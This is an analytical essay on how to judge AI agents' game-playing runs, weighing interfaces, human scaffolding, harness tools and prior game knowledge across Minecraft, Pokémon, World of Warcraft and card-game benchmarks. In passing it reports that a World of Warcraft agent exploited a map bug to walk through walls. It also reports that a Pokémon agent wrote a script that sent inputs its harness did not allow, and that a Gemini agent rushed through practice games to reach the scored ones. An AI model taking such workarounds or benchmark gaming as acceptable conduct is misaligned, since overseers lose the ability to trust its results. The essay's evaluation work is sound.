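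The gap is much wider when agents write programs. *A team of Gemini 4 Argon agents beats Minecraft* (Faldor, Singh and Raileanu, 2026) describes a run in which four agents controlled players through Mineflayer, an open-source library for Minecraft bots. The agents wrote a total of 2,783 programs in 27 hours and 14 minutes. If each agent ran one program at a time without a break, the average program covered about two minutes and 20 seconds of play. In that time, a program could make a player walk to a tree, cut it down, make planks and retreat from a monster without calling the model.

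The interface changes what the model has to be good at. An agent with a screen interface has to look, reason and press something for each action, and one slow response may get it killed. An agent that writes programs has to predict what could go wrong and include a response in the code. The program then reacts to the dangers the agent predicted faster than any person could, but it may carry on digging during an attack the agent didn't predict.

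Step size also affects how easily an agent loses track of its plan. An agent that makes ten thousand small decisions fills its context window with clicks and coordinates, so it has to summarize its history more often and can keep less of its plan in context than one that makes a few hundred large decisions. A completion report should therefore give the total number of commands, along with an example of a typical command and what it achieved.

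### Whether the game waits

Civilization VI is turn-based, so nothing happens while the model reasons. Andrews and colleagues report that a game took two to eight hours, but a slower model would not have been at a disadvantage in the game.

A real-time game can work in the same way if the harness pauses it. tbreak reports that when GPT-6 Astra played Portal, the game stopped each time the model processed what it saw and chose its next action. Only about two of the run's 24 hours were active play.

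Pausing Portal between actions removes much of the difficulty of carrying out a solution, though it doesn't make the puzzles easier to understand. Some chambers require a player to place a portal while falling or to get through a door before it closes. An agent that acts only while the game is paused can study each moment for as long as it needs. A person who could pause the game in the same way would also find these chambers easier.

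Pausing matters even more in games with combat. An agent that can pause during a raid or a monster attack has time to respond to each blow. If the game keeps running, the same agent may lose because it takes ten seconds to answer. The result then depends partly on the model's speed, and a faster but less capable model could do better. A report therefore needs to state whether the game ran continuously and, if it paused, whether the agent chose to pause it or the harness did so automatically.

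### Minecraft played from the screen

Vals AI's Minecraft test of GPT-6 Astra in September 2026 shows what an agent faces without a structured-state interface. Minecraft has no score to maximize, but it has a recognized ending, defeating the Ender Dragon. To reach the dragon, a player has to open a portal with up to 12 eyes of ender, each made from an ender pearl and powder from a blaze rod. Blaze rods come from monsters in the Nether, a dangerous second dimension that the player has to find a way into.

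According to IT之家's *Vals AI评测GPT-6 Astra* (2026), the agent built a semi-automatic farm for killing blazes and collected six blaze rods. It then killed several endermen, a type of tall monster, in one of the Nether's forests and collected three ender pearls. Six rods make enough powder for 12 eyes of ender, so the agent had about all the rods it needed but only a quarter of the pearls.

The agent kept these items in a wooden chest at its camp, next to the bed where it would respawn (return to life after dying). A creeper, a green monster that approaches quietly and explodes, then destroyed the chest and the bed. The agent lost nearly all the valuable items it had collected in over a hundred hours. The game world and the agent's knowledge of it remained, so it could have started collecting again.

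The agent grew potatoes for several hours. It repeatedly reminded itself to carry important items at all times and never leave them in an unprotected chest. It also became wary of anything green. It mistook sugar cane for a creeper and wrote itself a reminder that the tall green thing ahead was sugar cane. Viewers watching live on Twitch urged it to get on with the adventure, but it kept farming, and the test ended after 141 hours without a completion.

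The agent may have drawn a reasonable lesson from the loss and then applied it too widely, which is a simpler explanation than the sadness or trauma described in press accounts. An agent keeps rereading its own reminders, so a warning about creepers could keep it cautious long after the danger has passed. Nobody has established that this happened, but it could be tested by deleting the warnings and seeing whether the agent goes exploring again.

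Astra's confusion of sugar cane with a monster is also the best clue to its interface. An agent that reads block names as text has no reason to make that mistake, but one that looks at green pixels on a screen might. Astra therefore seems to have played through ordinary computer control and had to identify objects by sight, which a structured-state interface would have done for it.

A screen also doesn't guarantee that an agent notices what matters. In Vals AI's own record, which Tom's Hardware quotes, Astra discovers the loss only some time after the explosion, on a rainy day. A Minecraft player sees only what is in front of the camera, and an agent sees even less, because it gets separate images and may miss what happens between them. The sensorium effect is therefore a matter of degree. The screen shows many things at once without a query, but an agent can still miss something important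 by facing the wrong way.

### A later team that reached the dragon

A month later, a team of four Gemini agents reached the ending that Astra had not reached. Faldor and colleagues placed the agents in a randomly generated world on Easy difficulty and told them to defeat the Ender Dragon. The agents shared a memory, used the game's chat to talk and decided who would do what. *Google DeepMind says four AI agents beat Minecraft in 27 hours* (Tom's Hardware) gives an estimated cost of $520 in tokens.

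The team had its first ender pearls after 3 hours and 6 minutes and its first blaze rods after 4 hours and 17 minutes. Astra needed many times longer to collect similar items. The interface may explain some of the difference, since Mineflayer provides the names and positions of nearby blocks and creatures, and a program can dig or attack with a single function call. But the two runs also used different models and different numbers of agents. Four players can gather materials in four places at once and recover a teammate's items after a death. The comparison shows that agents using a code library can reach the ending, but not how much of the improvement came from the library.

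Minecraft was still dangerous with the structured-state interface. The team died 605 times, or about once per agent every 11 minutes. Astra's run stalled after a single disaster, while the Gemini agents kept going despite constantly losing equipment.

The agents also spent nearly half of the run on the final fight. They entered the dragon's dimension after 13 hours and 33 minutes, then took another 13 hours to destroy the ten crystals that heal the dragon. Most of these crystals stand in the open on top of tall pillars, and human players usually shoot them with arrows. A program can calculate the angle of a shot exactly, so aiming should have been one of the easier parts. But the agents still had to survive long enough to shoot, get back after each death and debug the code that did all this.

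Mineflayer may also have given the agents information that a human player lacks. A Minecraft server sends each player's computer the surrounding terrain in large pieces, including ore buried in rock. The normal game draws only the visible surfaces, but a Mineflayer program can search all the terrain data for diamonds and dig straight to them. To find out whether the Gemini agents benefited from this, a reader could look for such searches in the programs they wrote.

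### When the interface supplies the answers

The clearest case of an interface revealing too much is from World of Warcraft, an online role-playing game. In October 2026, Downing reported in *ChatGPT-6 Astra plays World of Warcraft 'blind'* that GPT-6 Astra had cleared the starting zone for orc characters in 40 minutes without dying, though it never saw an image of the game. The run covered only the opening area of a very large game, so it isn't a completion, but it shows how much an interface can help an agent.

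The agent played through agent-wow, an open-source program that connected it to a private server running a recreation of the game. 林昭衡 (2026), in *AI 玩遊戲不看畫面！*, explains that the agent used three sources of information. It intercepted 28 types of message from the server and wrote Python code that turned them into a model of the world around its character. It read the server's database files, which list who gives each quest, what the player has to hand in and where enemies appear. When it found it had no route-planning tool, it wrote one in C++ that used the server's map of where characters can walk.

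Of these three sources, the server messages are the least troubling. A normal copy of World of Warcraft receives the same kind of messages and turns them into pictures. An agent that reads them directly skips the work of vision, but it gets mostly information a player's computer already has. The database and the walking map are on the server, which doesn't send the full quest and enemy tables to a player's computer. The agent could look up the answers before it set out, while a person new to the zone has to talk to characters, read their directions and search for the right cave, sometimes running into enemies along the way.

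In *GPT-6 Astra盲打魔兽世界，40分钟刷穿新手村*, 克雷西 (2026) more generously describes an agent that worked out the game from data without anyone teaching it how to play. The agent did make some good decisions before entering the last cave. It sold junk, switched to better weapons, learned new skills from a trainer and picked up both of the cave's quests so that it only had to go in once. 克雷西 notes that the prompt didn't advise any of this. But planning an efficient trip is much easier for an agent that already knows what each quest requires and where to find it, so these decisions are better evidence of planning than of exploration.

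The project's developer compares the database files to Wowhead, a website where players look up quests, and suggests that the agent did the equivalent of a few hours of reading. The comparison is fair for the quest details, which are public. But a player who had studied every quest in advance would also finish quickly, and few people would say that player had discovered how the zone works. The walking map gave the agent more than a guide would. In several places it marked a route as open where there should have been a wall, and the agent walked straight through, which the developer regards as exploiting a bug.

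Building these tools was impressive. The agent recognized that it couldn't plan routes and wrote software to do it, an ability that is useful in many kinds of work. The run is therefore fairly strong evidence of the model's programming ability, but weak evidence of how it would handle an unfamiliar place.

Leaks can be much smaller than this. In CivBench's sample text, the agent reads that Babylon has six cities, four of them "in fog". A human player would probably have to scout for those cities or estimate their number from Babylon's score. One extra number is unlikely to decide a game, but it shows that even careful designers can let hidden information through. To find leaks, a reader can read a few samples of what the agent received and ask how a human player in the same position would have learned each fact.

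### What a structured-state interface removes and adds

A structured-state interface removes most of the difficulty of vision, because the agent reads "sugar cane" and doesn't have to tell it apart from a creeper. It also removes most of the difficulty of aiming, because the agent names a target or coordinates and the software handles the aiming. It often reduces time pressure too, either because the game waits or because a program can react without waiting for the model. But a screen interface with automatic pauses, as in Portal, also reduces time pressure, so readers should check the timing separately.

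But the agent doesn't see the whole scene at once, so it has to know which questions matter before it has seen any sign of trouble. That is hard when the trouble is a slow change on the far side of the map. The agent also has to reconstruct layouts from lists of positions, which is where Claude got confused in the FactoMCP project.

Whether structured state helps an agent more than it hurts depends on the game. It probably does in Minecraft or an action game, where players must constantly recognize things and react to them. In Civilization VI, which requires little aiming and has no time pressure, the agent gains less from structured state, and failing to notice a distant rival can do serious harm. A win with structured state is good evidence of planning but weak evidence that the model could play from the screen. If the agent loses, the model may have planned badly or may simply not have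 requested the information it needed.

An experiment could separate these explanations for CivBench by adding each rival's progress toward victory to the text the agent receives at the end of every turn and changing nothing else. Andrews and colleagues suggest that interfaces might help if they provide critical information without the agent requesting it, but they haven't tested this. If agents won more often with the added text, the sensorium effect would account for some of their defeats. If they kept losing at the same rate, the main problem would be how they use the information.

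## Counting the human help before and during a run

Besides providing the interface for a run, people write prompts, build helper tools, choose settings, restart stalled programs and decide which attempt to publish. All of this is human scaffolding, and a reader who wants to know how much the model did has to list it.

The best records of human help come from Pokémon, because several developers streamed their runs in 2025 and 2026 and discussed their harnesses publicly. Pokémon games are role-playing games, not strategy games. The player follows a mostly fixed story, trains creatures to fight, wins badges from eight gym leaders and finally beats a champion. A bad decision rarely does as much lasting damage as it can in RimWorld. But in both kinds of game, readers need to know how much of the result came from the model and how much from the people who built its harness.

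### A list in three periods

1. **Before the run.** List everything that was in place when the agent took its first action: the interface, helper tools, the full prompt, game settings, mods, the spending limit and any files left over from earlier attempts. The evidence is the code and the prompt, ideally with a history of changes to both.

2. **During the run.** List everything a person did between the first action and the ending, such as answering a question, repeating an instruction, restarting the software or fixing the harness. A complete log with times should show most of this, and any long gap in it is worth asking about.

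3. **After the run.** List how many attempts there were, which one the author published and what the author cut from the video. Usually only the author knows.

For each item, it helps to note what problem led somebody to add it and whether it would help in a different game. A harness that summarizes the agent's history every hundred actions would help with almost any long task, but a tool for solving one type of puzzle helps only where that puzzle appears, and somebody probably built it because they knew the game included that puzzle.

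Tools that the agent builds for itself belong in a separate list. When Google's Gemini 3 Pro played Pokémon, its harness didn't allow the complex button sequences needed to rename a creature. The agent wrote a script that sent them anyway, according to Quantum Zeitgeist's *Google AI Agent Achieves Pokémon Victory with “Operation Zombie Phoenix”*, although a person had given the agent the ability to define new tools.

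### Why help before the run is easy to miss

The log shows any message sent during a run, but it doesn't show why people built the tools that were there from the start, so those tools look like ordinary equipment. An author can truthfully write that nobody intervened during the run, even if the harness contains months of lessons from failed attempts at the same game.

Joel Zhang, a software engineer unaffiliated with Google, ran Gemini 2.5 Pro through Pokémon Blue on Twitch. Google's technical report on the model, *Gemini 2.5* (2025), covers two complete runs. The first began in March 2025 and took 813 hours, and Zhang modified the harness as difficulties arose. The second began in May with the finished harness and took 406.5 hours. Google calls the second run "fully autonomous", which is accurate for the run itself, but Zhang had developed the harness during a complete playthrough of the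 same game.

One of Zhang's additions was a second copy of Gemini dedicated to the puzzles in Victory Road, a cave near the end of the game where the player has to push boulders into the right places. In *Gemini Plays Pokemon* (2025), he explains that Gemini could occasionally solve these puzzles alone, but that the dedicated copy was more reliable. In the second run, the agent had this helper long before it reached the cave. The helper probably saved time, but it can't be the only reason the total halved, because Zhang had also switched to a newer version of Gemini 2.5 Pro.

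Zhang's policy for the second run was to step in only if a limitation of the system left the agent completely stuck, which he might take weeks to conclude. He would then improve the harness and start again. This policy is reasonable, but it moves help from during one run to before the next, so a run that finishes will look free of intervention however many fixes came before it. Zhang restarted the second run after five days so that it would begin alongside a new run by Claude. He describes the restarted run as identical apart from minor improvements to the harness.

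Prompts can contain even more direct help. In a 2025 competition to reach the first badge of Pokémon Emerald, a team called Deepest entered an agent that it described as "fully autonomous". Deepest was strict about the interface, and the agent could navigate only by the parts of the map it had explored. But the team's own account in *The PokeAgent Challenge* (Karten, Grigsby and colleagues, 2026) also describes a guidebook. It contained the place to meet the agent's rival, an instruction to choose Mudkip (a creature with an advantage over the first gym leader), and pictures of important buildings that are hard to tell apart. Nobody had to intervene during play because a person had already made some of the agent's decisions.

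A prompt can contain lessons from earlier failures without giving away anything about the game. Hu (2026), in *I replicated the vision-only Pokémon run Anthropic showcased*, describes a deliberately minimal harness of about 800 lines of code. Its prompt tells the agent to treat its own notes as guesses. Hu added this rule after a small model wrote in its notes that it couldn't move in any direction, then believed the note for more than 1,800 turns until Hu abandoned the run. According to Hu, every rule in the prompt came from an earlier failure. Someone who read only the final prompt might see the rules as sensible general advice and not count them as help.

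### What the best-known Pokémon harnesses supplied

News coverage tended to reduce each Pokémon run to one number. The table also lists what the model received besides screenshots and buttons. Details of the first harness come from Zhang's account. Details of the others come from Karten and colleagues, who describe them as they were around mid-2025, so the harness for Gemini 3 Pro may have changed by the time of its run.

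| Run | Reported result | Extra information | Tools and helpers | Memory |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gemini 2.5 Pro, Pokémon Blue | Finished in 406.5 hours | Grid over the screen; data from the game's memory; text map of explored areas | Pathfinding, boulder and critic agents | Summary about every 100 actions |
| GPT-5, Pokémon Red | Finished in 6,470 steps | Location, creatures, money, tile colors | Minimap that the model built | Goal tracker and notepad |
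| Gemini 3 Pro, game not given with the figure | Finished in 173 hours | Positions of objects; which tiles it could walk on | Pathfinding agent; code; tools that the model wrote | Notepad and map markers |
| Claude 3.7 Sonnet, Pokémon Red | About 35,000 actions for a small part of the game | Location, creatures, which tiles it could walk on | Automatic pathfinder | Summaries in files and a knowledge base |

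Gemini 2.5 Pro struggled to read the Game Boy screen, so its harness extracted the necessary information from the game's memory and gave it to the model as text. When Zhang removed the images for part of the game, the model did about as well. The completion is therefore fairly good evidence that Gemini could pursue a long series of goals, but weak evidence that it could play from what was on the screen.

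Every 25 turns, the critic agent reviewed the last 100 actions and suggested what to do next. Its advice came from Gemini's own training rather than an outside guide, and was often wrong. Zhang says he gave the model only one specific hint during the first run, which was to talk to a certain character twice to get a key.

GPT-5 completed Pokémon Red in 6,470 steps, a big improvement on the 18,184 that OpenAI's earlier o3 needed, according to TechRadar's *GPT-5 just completed Pokémon Red in a new world-record time*. Mein-MMO's *ChatGPT has been playing Pokémon on the GameBoy for a week* describes a minimap that helped GPT-5 track its position.

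Claude progressed much more slowly. David Hershey, an Anthropic employee, ran its attempts on Pokémon Red with a leaner harness. When Julian Bradshaw compared the two projects in *Is Gemini now better than Claude at Pokémon?*, Gemini was clearly ahead after about 68,000 actions in its run at the time, compared with about 215,000 in Claude's. But Gemini also received more detailed text labels and a text version of its minimap, which mattered because neither model read the screen well. Bradshaw concluded that the comparison was not a rigorous benchmark.

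Claude's harness had an automatic navigation tool, while Gemini had to plan its own routes or call another copy of itself to plan them, so Claude's harness wasn't leaner in every respect. This is a good reason to list each harness's components instead of calling one "minimal" and another "heavy".

Claude Opus 4.7 finished Pokémon Red in 2026, but progress from one Claude model to the next is hard to measure because Hershey's harness changed fairly often. *A Year Late, Claude Finally Beats Pokémon* describes a change that let the agent flee wild creatures in fewer steps. This saved context window space in Victory Road, where encounters are frequent. Nobody knows how earlier Claude models would have done with the same change, because full runs take too long and cost too much to repeat.

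### Why the headline figures can't be compared

Karten and colleagues argue that these results don't show which model plays better. The runs used different games and harnesses, and the projects count "steps", "actions" or "turns" with no shared definition. The decision counts from Hu's run and GPT-5's, for example, aren't directly comparable, because the two runs were on different games and each harness determines how many buttons the agent can press in one decision. Hu's agent made 1,785 decisions to win a single badge, more than a quarter of GPT-5's total for a whole game.

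Hours are no better a measure, because the streamed runs froze the game between actions, so the total depends heavily on how quickly the model responds. The 173 hours for Gemini 3 Pro need particular caution because Karten and colleagues don't say which game the figure refers to, and at least one person following these projects put the model's run of Pokémon Crystal at about 424 hours.

To make comparisons possible, Karten and colleagues describe each system by the information it receives, its tools, its memory, its feedback on its own decisions and any special training for the game. They also created a standard test, the PokéAgent Challenge, in which an agent plays Pokémon Emerald from the start to the first badge, passing 15 milestones. The agent receives screenshots and a few facts about its creatures, but not the state of puzzles, moving obstacles or its items. The game keeps running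 while the model reasons. The organizers rank agents by milestones reached, then by time, then by number of actions. Each response in which the agent presses buttons counts as one action, however many it presses.

Even with shared rules, the ranking depends on the measure. In the 2025 competition, six of the 22 teams with valid entries reached the badge. Deepest came fifth by time, at 2 hours and 4 minutes, but used the fewest actions of any team, 649. The winner took 40 minutes and 1,608 actions. The winning team had a language model write scripts for parts of the route, then trained small, fast networks on them, rather than using a language model to choose each move.

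### One model in several harnesses

The most useful way to test a harness is to keep the model the same and change the software around it. Karten and colleagues found that leading models with no harness completed effectively 0% of the route. The models wandered aimlessly, repeated failed actions or got stuck in dialogue.

The researchers then tried general-purpose coding agents, including Claude Code and Codex, with tools for reading the game state, pressing buttons and finding paths. These agents did better than the bare models but struggled to stay coherent over thousands of decisions, and often misjudged how far they had got in the story. The same models succeeded in the researchers' own harness. It adds separate agents for planning, for battles, for gym puzzles, for checking whether an objective has really been completed, and for working out why the agent is stuck.

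That harness made the difference between failing and finishing, but completion times still varied a lot between models. Gemini 3 Flash took about 2 hours 24 minutes on average, while Claude Sonnet 4.5 took from 6 hours 25 minutes to 20 hours 45 minutes.

This is strong evidence that harnesses mattered for the models of early 2026, but weaker evidence about which components mattered, because the researchers' harness differs from the coding agents in many ways at once. Its designers also built it for Pokémon, which gives it an advantage on this task. For instance, when the agent gets stuck, one helper can compare the agent's situation with true map data. Removing one helper at a time would show where the improvement came from.

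Two years of Pokémon projects also suggest that such help accumulates easily. *Research Notes* describes running Claude 3.7, Gemini 2.5 Pro and o3 on Pokémon Red, starting with Hershey's basic harness. Its author watched Claude play, noted what might improve the results and made many changes to the prompt. Each change may be small, but together they fit the harness to the game.

A newer benchmark, *SpeedrunBench* (2026), compares current models in a shared set-up and counts frames, the individual images the game produces. Unlike a step, a frame means the same thing in every harness. Claude Opus 5 reached the first badge of Pokémon Blue in 160,021 frames, GPT-5.6 Sol in 283,474 and Grok 4.6 in 477,140. Kimi K3 didn't get that far. Reporting only whether each model won the badge would have hidden the differences between the first three.

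The benchmark also has an offline mode, in which agents improve a route over repeated attempts and some start from a recording of an earlier run. *SpeedrunBench* found that, in this mode, the budget for trying things out within a turn affected the result more than the choice of model. Weaker agents reached the goal only with the recording. Budgets and starting recordings therefore count as help before the run, even though neither looks like a hint.

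### Claude Fable 5 and the vision-only run

In June 2026, Anthropic announced that Claude Fable 5 had finished Pokémon FireRed, a remake of Pokémon Red, with a "minimal, vision-only harness". According to Anthropic's *Claude Fable 5 and Mythos 5*, the model used only raw screenshots, without maps, navigation aids or extra information about the state of the game. Earlier Claude models had struggled with FireRed even with additional tools.

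The run suggests that newer models need much less help. This model didn't need the helpers that read the screen and found paths, which were central to Gemini's completion a year earlier. The finding that a bare model makes almost no progress in Pokémon may soon be out of date. However, the "minimal" harness almost certainly still included notes or summaries, because the run was so long.

Anthropic didn't publish the harness, the number of steps, the cost or the number of attempts, so Hu tried to reproduce the first part of the run. In Hu's harness, Fable 5 received one screenshot and its own notes each turn. The harness replaced the older history with a summary every 20 turns, and the game didn't pause while the model reasoned. Fable 5 won the first badge after 1,785 turns, at a cost of $65.40. This result supports Anthropic's claim about how little help the model needs, but it doesn't confirm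 the full completion because Hu stopped at 2,000 turns. Judging by the logs, Fable 5 also seems to have relied heavily on what it already knew about the game, which is a separate issue from the harness.

The label "vision-only" also needs checking. Hu examined nine open-source harnesses for playing Pokémon and found that only one gave the model screenshots alone. Some of the others were advertised as vision-only but also read the player character's coordinates from the game's memory and added them to the prompt.

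### The reply that people use tools too

Defenders of these harnesses point out that people also use aids when they play, such as wikis, mods that improve the display and maps they draw themselves. Zhang makes this argument about Gemini's minimap, which fills in only as the agent explores. He says it makes up for a limitation, because people form a mental map as they play and current models can't do that by themselves.

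Whether human help weakens a result depends on what the author claims. If the author claims only that a particular model with a particular harness can finish the game, the help is part of what is being tested and doesn't weaken the result. If the author claims that the model deserves the credit, the help weakens that claim, even if people have similar tools.

For a comparison with human players, the reply holds when the people could use the same tool and the tool leaves the decisions to the player. A RimWorld mod that shows more information on screen passes this test if human players have it too. Zhang's minimap comes close to passing because it records places the agent has already visited. His boulder helper does not come close, because it does the reasoning for a puzzle that a human player would have to solve.

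A person who fails in Victory Road remembers it and plays better next time. When an agent fails and a developer adds a helper, the developer, not the model, has learned from the failure. The improved system may be very useful, but it doesn't show that the agent could have recovered on its own.

Karten and colleagues found that access to Pokémon wikis sometimes made their agent play worse, because it found contradictory advice or followed instructions for a different version of the game. They removed the access for their main tests. Anyone listing the help an agent had should therefore not assume that every item made the task easier.

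### The list for the RimWorld and Factorio runs

| Period | RimWorld | Factorio |
|---|---|---|
| Before | RimMolt; speed and display mods; detailed instruction; low difficulty; permission to reroll the start and search the web; top subscription plan. **Unknown:** earlier attempts; whether the agent started with any notes; how far RimMolt's developer had tuned it | Python library and game manager; lessons from earlier attempts; enemies off; low thinking level. **Unknown:** the prompt; what helper functions the library contains; changes made after earlier failures |
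| During | One halt, after which Apocriton repeated the instruction and told the agent not to stop again. **Unknown:** any restart or repair of the software | Madden let the run continue past its planned end. **Unknown:** any new instruction, restart, reloaded save or change to the library |
| After | Apocriton published video, the agent's files and a follow-up discussion. **Unknown:** any unpublished runs | Madden published a timelapse and production data, and mentioned failures with GPT-5.5. **Unknown:** the number of attempts with GPT-5.6 Sol |

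The table omits the RimWorld agent's strategy guide because 焦生肉 reports that the agent wrote it. It includes the repeated instruction because the run might have ended at the halt without it. The result is stronger evidence that GPT-6 Astra made the game decisions itself than that it could run unattended from start to finish.

The opening instruction also ends with the command "/goal", which may turn on a feature of the agent software that keeps the model working toward a stated goal. If so, some of the agent's persistence came from that feature, and the same model might have stopped more often in other software.

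For Factorio, the biggest unknown is what Madden built into the library before the run. If he wrote functions to handle specific earlier failures, the library may have done for this agent what the boulder helper did for Gemini. The library's code and change history would settle much of this, and would be more informative than further video of the run.

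## Separating skill from knowledge of the game

Removing the helper tools from a harness doesn't remove what the model already knows. Even in Hu's minimal harness, Claude Fable 5 seemed to draw heavily on its memory of Pokémon. An agent's knowledge of a game can come from four sources:

- Training data. The model may have read wikis, strategy guides and forum threads long before anybody started the run. This is its prior game knowledge.
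- Web search during play. An agent with internet access can look up an answer when it meets a problem.
- Guides that people supply. These include walkthroughs and hints in the prompt, such as the guidebook that the Deepest team gave its Pokémon agent.
- Self-written notes. The agent records what happened in its own games and reads the record later.

Only notes that an agent wrote itself can show that it learned something by playing, and even these may contain facts it copied from a wiki or remembered from training.

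### Why a popular game makes planning hard to see

Suppose a RimWorld agent plants a fast-growing crop on the first day, builds a cold room before summer and puts its best shooter behind sandbags. It could have worked out each step from the state of the colony, or it could have repeated advice from dozens of beginners' guides. The logged actions would be the same either way. The model's written reasoning doesn't show which happened, because a model can produce good reasons for a move it memorized. We can tell the difference when the standard advice is wrong for the situation.

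Knowing a strategy is also different from carrying it out. An agent may know from a guide that it should build defenses before the first serious raid, but it still has to notice that a raid is likely, find the steel, choose a place and assign a colonist who can build. Claude's trouble with the two coal drills in the FactoMCP project was a failure of execution.

wraitii, in *AoE 2 LLM Benchmarks*, describes a similar gap in Age of Empires II, a real-time strategy game. Each model wrote a script that then played the game. The first draft by Anthropic's Opus was so good conceptually that wraitii put it down to knowledge of the game. All the models that wraitii could run produced a working script, but the results were "overall not amazing". wraitii ran the tests only a few times because of the cost.

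### A board game with few guides

One way to limit recall is to choose a game that few people have written about. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, chose Earthborne Rangers, in which the player explores a wilderness and pursues objectives. *AI doesn't get better at this board game with practice* (2026) explains that the game is fairly obscure, so models probably hadn't studied it in training, and that it consists almost entirely of cards, so weak vision shouldn't decide the result. The game also combines long-term strategy with turn-by-turn tactics, and mastering it can take a person dozens of playthroughs, which leaves plenty of room for learning.

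Each playthrough covers the first five days of a campaign that normally lasts 20 to 25 days, and takes a person two to four hours. The score is how many of 21 objectives the agent achieves. These are a mix of completed missions, unlocked rewards and notable events. In the basic condition, an agent plays ten times in a row, eight times for practice and then twice for a score. Epoch gives it the rulebook, a card database and a map, and encourages it to take notes and learn from its mistakes. The agent has no web access or strategy guide, so it has to rely on its training, these materials and its own notes.

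Epoch also ran a longer version with 30 playthroughs. Claude Opus 4.8, GPT-5.5 and Gemini 3.1 Pro did not improve across them, and all three stayed far below the expert human line of 20 objectives, which came from a single experienced player. In mid-July, Epoch began paying other people to play and offered a bonus for reaching 10 objectives, a level it labeled "better than AI", which gives a rough upper limit for the models' scores. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 beat GPT-5 and Opus 4.1 only because they started from a higher score.

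The agents' main tactical weakness was handling fatigue, the game's version of damage. Fatigue moves cards out of the player's deck, and the day ends when the deck is empty, so the same cards serve as health, time and resources. An expert takes about 0.6 fatigue per round and gets about 15 rounds a day. GPT-5.5 and Opus 4.8 each took 2.1 per round and got about 7.7 rounds, which is closer to random play (3.5 fatigue and 5.3 rounds) than to expert play. They often pursued an objective while a hostile creature was still active, when dealing with the creature first would have given them more rounds.

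The models also explored too little. Before each playthrough, the player builds a 24-card deck, and the strongest deck might allow twice the score of the weakest. Epoch identified 32 broad types of deck, but each model used a single type in at least half of its practice playthroughs, and some never tried a second. Gemini 3.1 Pro ended playthroughs 21 to 24 as fast as it could to reach the ones that counted.

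### What a strategy guide added

In another condition, Epoch gave the agents all the tactical and strategic advice that one experienced player could think of. This added 2 to 3.5 objectives, depending on the model, compared with the basic ten-playthrough condition. Epoch considers the gain modest for what it describes as essentially handing the models the answer key.

The small gain from the guide suggests that much of the agents' difficulty lay in applying the advice. If missing knowledge had been the main obstacle, the guide should have brought them much closer to 20. A player may know that fatigue is dangerous and still misjudge whether to deal with a creature or walk past it, given the cards in hand.

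But the guide may have been too vague. Experts often leave out steps they take without thinking. In late July, Epoch replaced the guide with one that recommends a specific deck and lists the steps for a high score, and the gain was larger. Part of the original shortfall therefore came from the advice. However, an agent that follows listed steps is carrying out somebody else's plan, so the larger gain is not evidence that it could have made the plan itself.

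The harness may also have lowered the agents' scores. Epoch AI's *Earthborne Rangers (EBR-bench)* reports a test of how full the context window should get before the harness compacts the history. With earlier compaction, GPT-5.5 scored 13.3 percentage points higher, a gain of about 2.8 objectives, or as much as the original guide added, while Claude Fable 5 scored 11.9 points lower. Epoch's informal trials with code execution, Claude Code and Codex produced no significant improvement. The launch scores were also noisy, with only one to three samples per model.

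Generality Labs, an auditing organization that Epoch hired, examined the benchmark in July. It found that the agents' notes contained contradictions and were filled with irrelevant anecdotes, and it suggested forcing the agents to reorganize their notes regularly. Epoch declined because it wants to measure whether a model does this unprompted. That choice is reasonable, but it means a low score can reflect poor note-keeping as well as poor play.

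### Newer models and a control for practice

The headline result from July is out of date, because GPT-6 Astra has since reached a perfect score on more than half of its attempts, according to Epoch AI's *Benjamin Ou*, a page that summarizes that researcher's reports. It did this with one card that let it skip much of the fatigue management and travel. Earlier models had used the card without exploiting it fully, but the best of Epoch's human players had found the same approach. Epoch calls this legitimate play but later banned the card, because it wants to measure more than the discovery of "one weird trick". The discovery is still good evidence of skill, since Astra is unlikely to have read about the trick in a guide. It isn't necessarily evidence of learning from practice, because a careful reading of the card database might be enough to find the trick.

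To isolate the effect of practice, Epoch now runs a control in which the agent gets only two playthroughs and has to score as high as possible immediately. The model has the same training in both conditions, so the difference between its ten-playthrough and two-playthrough scores is mostly due to practice. At the time of the July audit, these differences were negative or too small to distinguish from zero. By October, Claude Opus 5.5 gained five objectives from practice in one setting, and other leading models gained two or three.

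Ou's *AI can now learn from practice almost as much as humans* identifies Gemini 4 Neon, Gemini 4 Carbon and Claude Fable 5.2 as the first models to improve substantially over ten playthroughs. The comparison with people isn't exact. Epoch measures human learning from each person's first two playthroughs, which didn't count toward the score, so some people may not have tried their hardest at the start. That would exaggerate their improvement, and the models may be even closer to human learning than Epoch's figures show.

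This control would also suit other games. A high score on an agent's first attempt could come from training, reasoning or both, but an improvement over the same model's early attempts is much harder to attribute to training.

### Slay the Spire 2, before anyone had written the guides

A new game provides another test because a model can't have studied guides written after its training. Slay the Spire 2, which came out in March 2026, is a single-player card game in which the player builds a deck over a series of fights and starts again after dying. The game keeps the basic structure of the popular original but adds characters, cards and enemies, so an experimenter can compare a model's play on old and new material within one game.

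ndwang, in *Claude Plays Slay the Spire 2*, did this with about $100 of Claude usage that month. The agent received the full state of the game as text and could save notes between runs. It first played four games as the Necrobinder, a new character, starting with Claude Sonnet 4.6 and later switching to Claude Opus 4.6. It never beat the first major boss. The Necrobinder has a skeletal companion that absorbs damage and also powers an attack, so strengthening it helps both defense and offense. The game's text explained this every turn, but neither model built its play around it.

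Opus then played the Ironclad, a character from the original game. It got through the first act and deep into the second, where it met a boss that was new to the sequel. The boss started a countdown and gave the agent cards that could delay it. Opus let the countdown run out to see what would happen, and its character died.

Prior knowledge also did some harm. The agent repeatedly refused new cards to keep its deck small. Experienced players often recommend a small deck, but that advice applies later in a run, when the deck already has strong cards. Following it from the start left the agent with weak cards in fights it needed to win.

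ndwang calls the game "a near-perfect controlled experiment", which is too strong. The sample was four games with one character and a run with the other. Sonnet played some of the Necrobinder games and none of the Ironclad run, and the Ironclad is also simpler to play. The notes may have interfered as well. Sonnet had written about items it owned in its own games, and Opus later read these notes and believed that it owned the same items. The test is a useful description of how agents failed on new material in March, but it can't show how much of the difference came from knowledge.

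*AgenticSTS* (Cheng, Jiang and colleagues, 2026) describes a more careful test on the same game. The harness builds a new prompt for every decision from separate parts, so the researchers could remove one type of knowledge without disturbing much else. They used Gemini 3.1 Pro, which Google released in February, before the game came out. The agent played ten games in each condition at the lowest difficulty.

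| What the agent had | Wins out of 10 |
|---|---|
| Reduced prompt, no strategy guides or summaries of past games | 3 |
| Full prompt, no guides or summaries | 4 |
| Full prompt and guides written by people | 6 |
| Full prompt and guides filled in from templates | 6 |
| Full prompt, guides written by people and summaries of past games | 6 |

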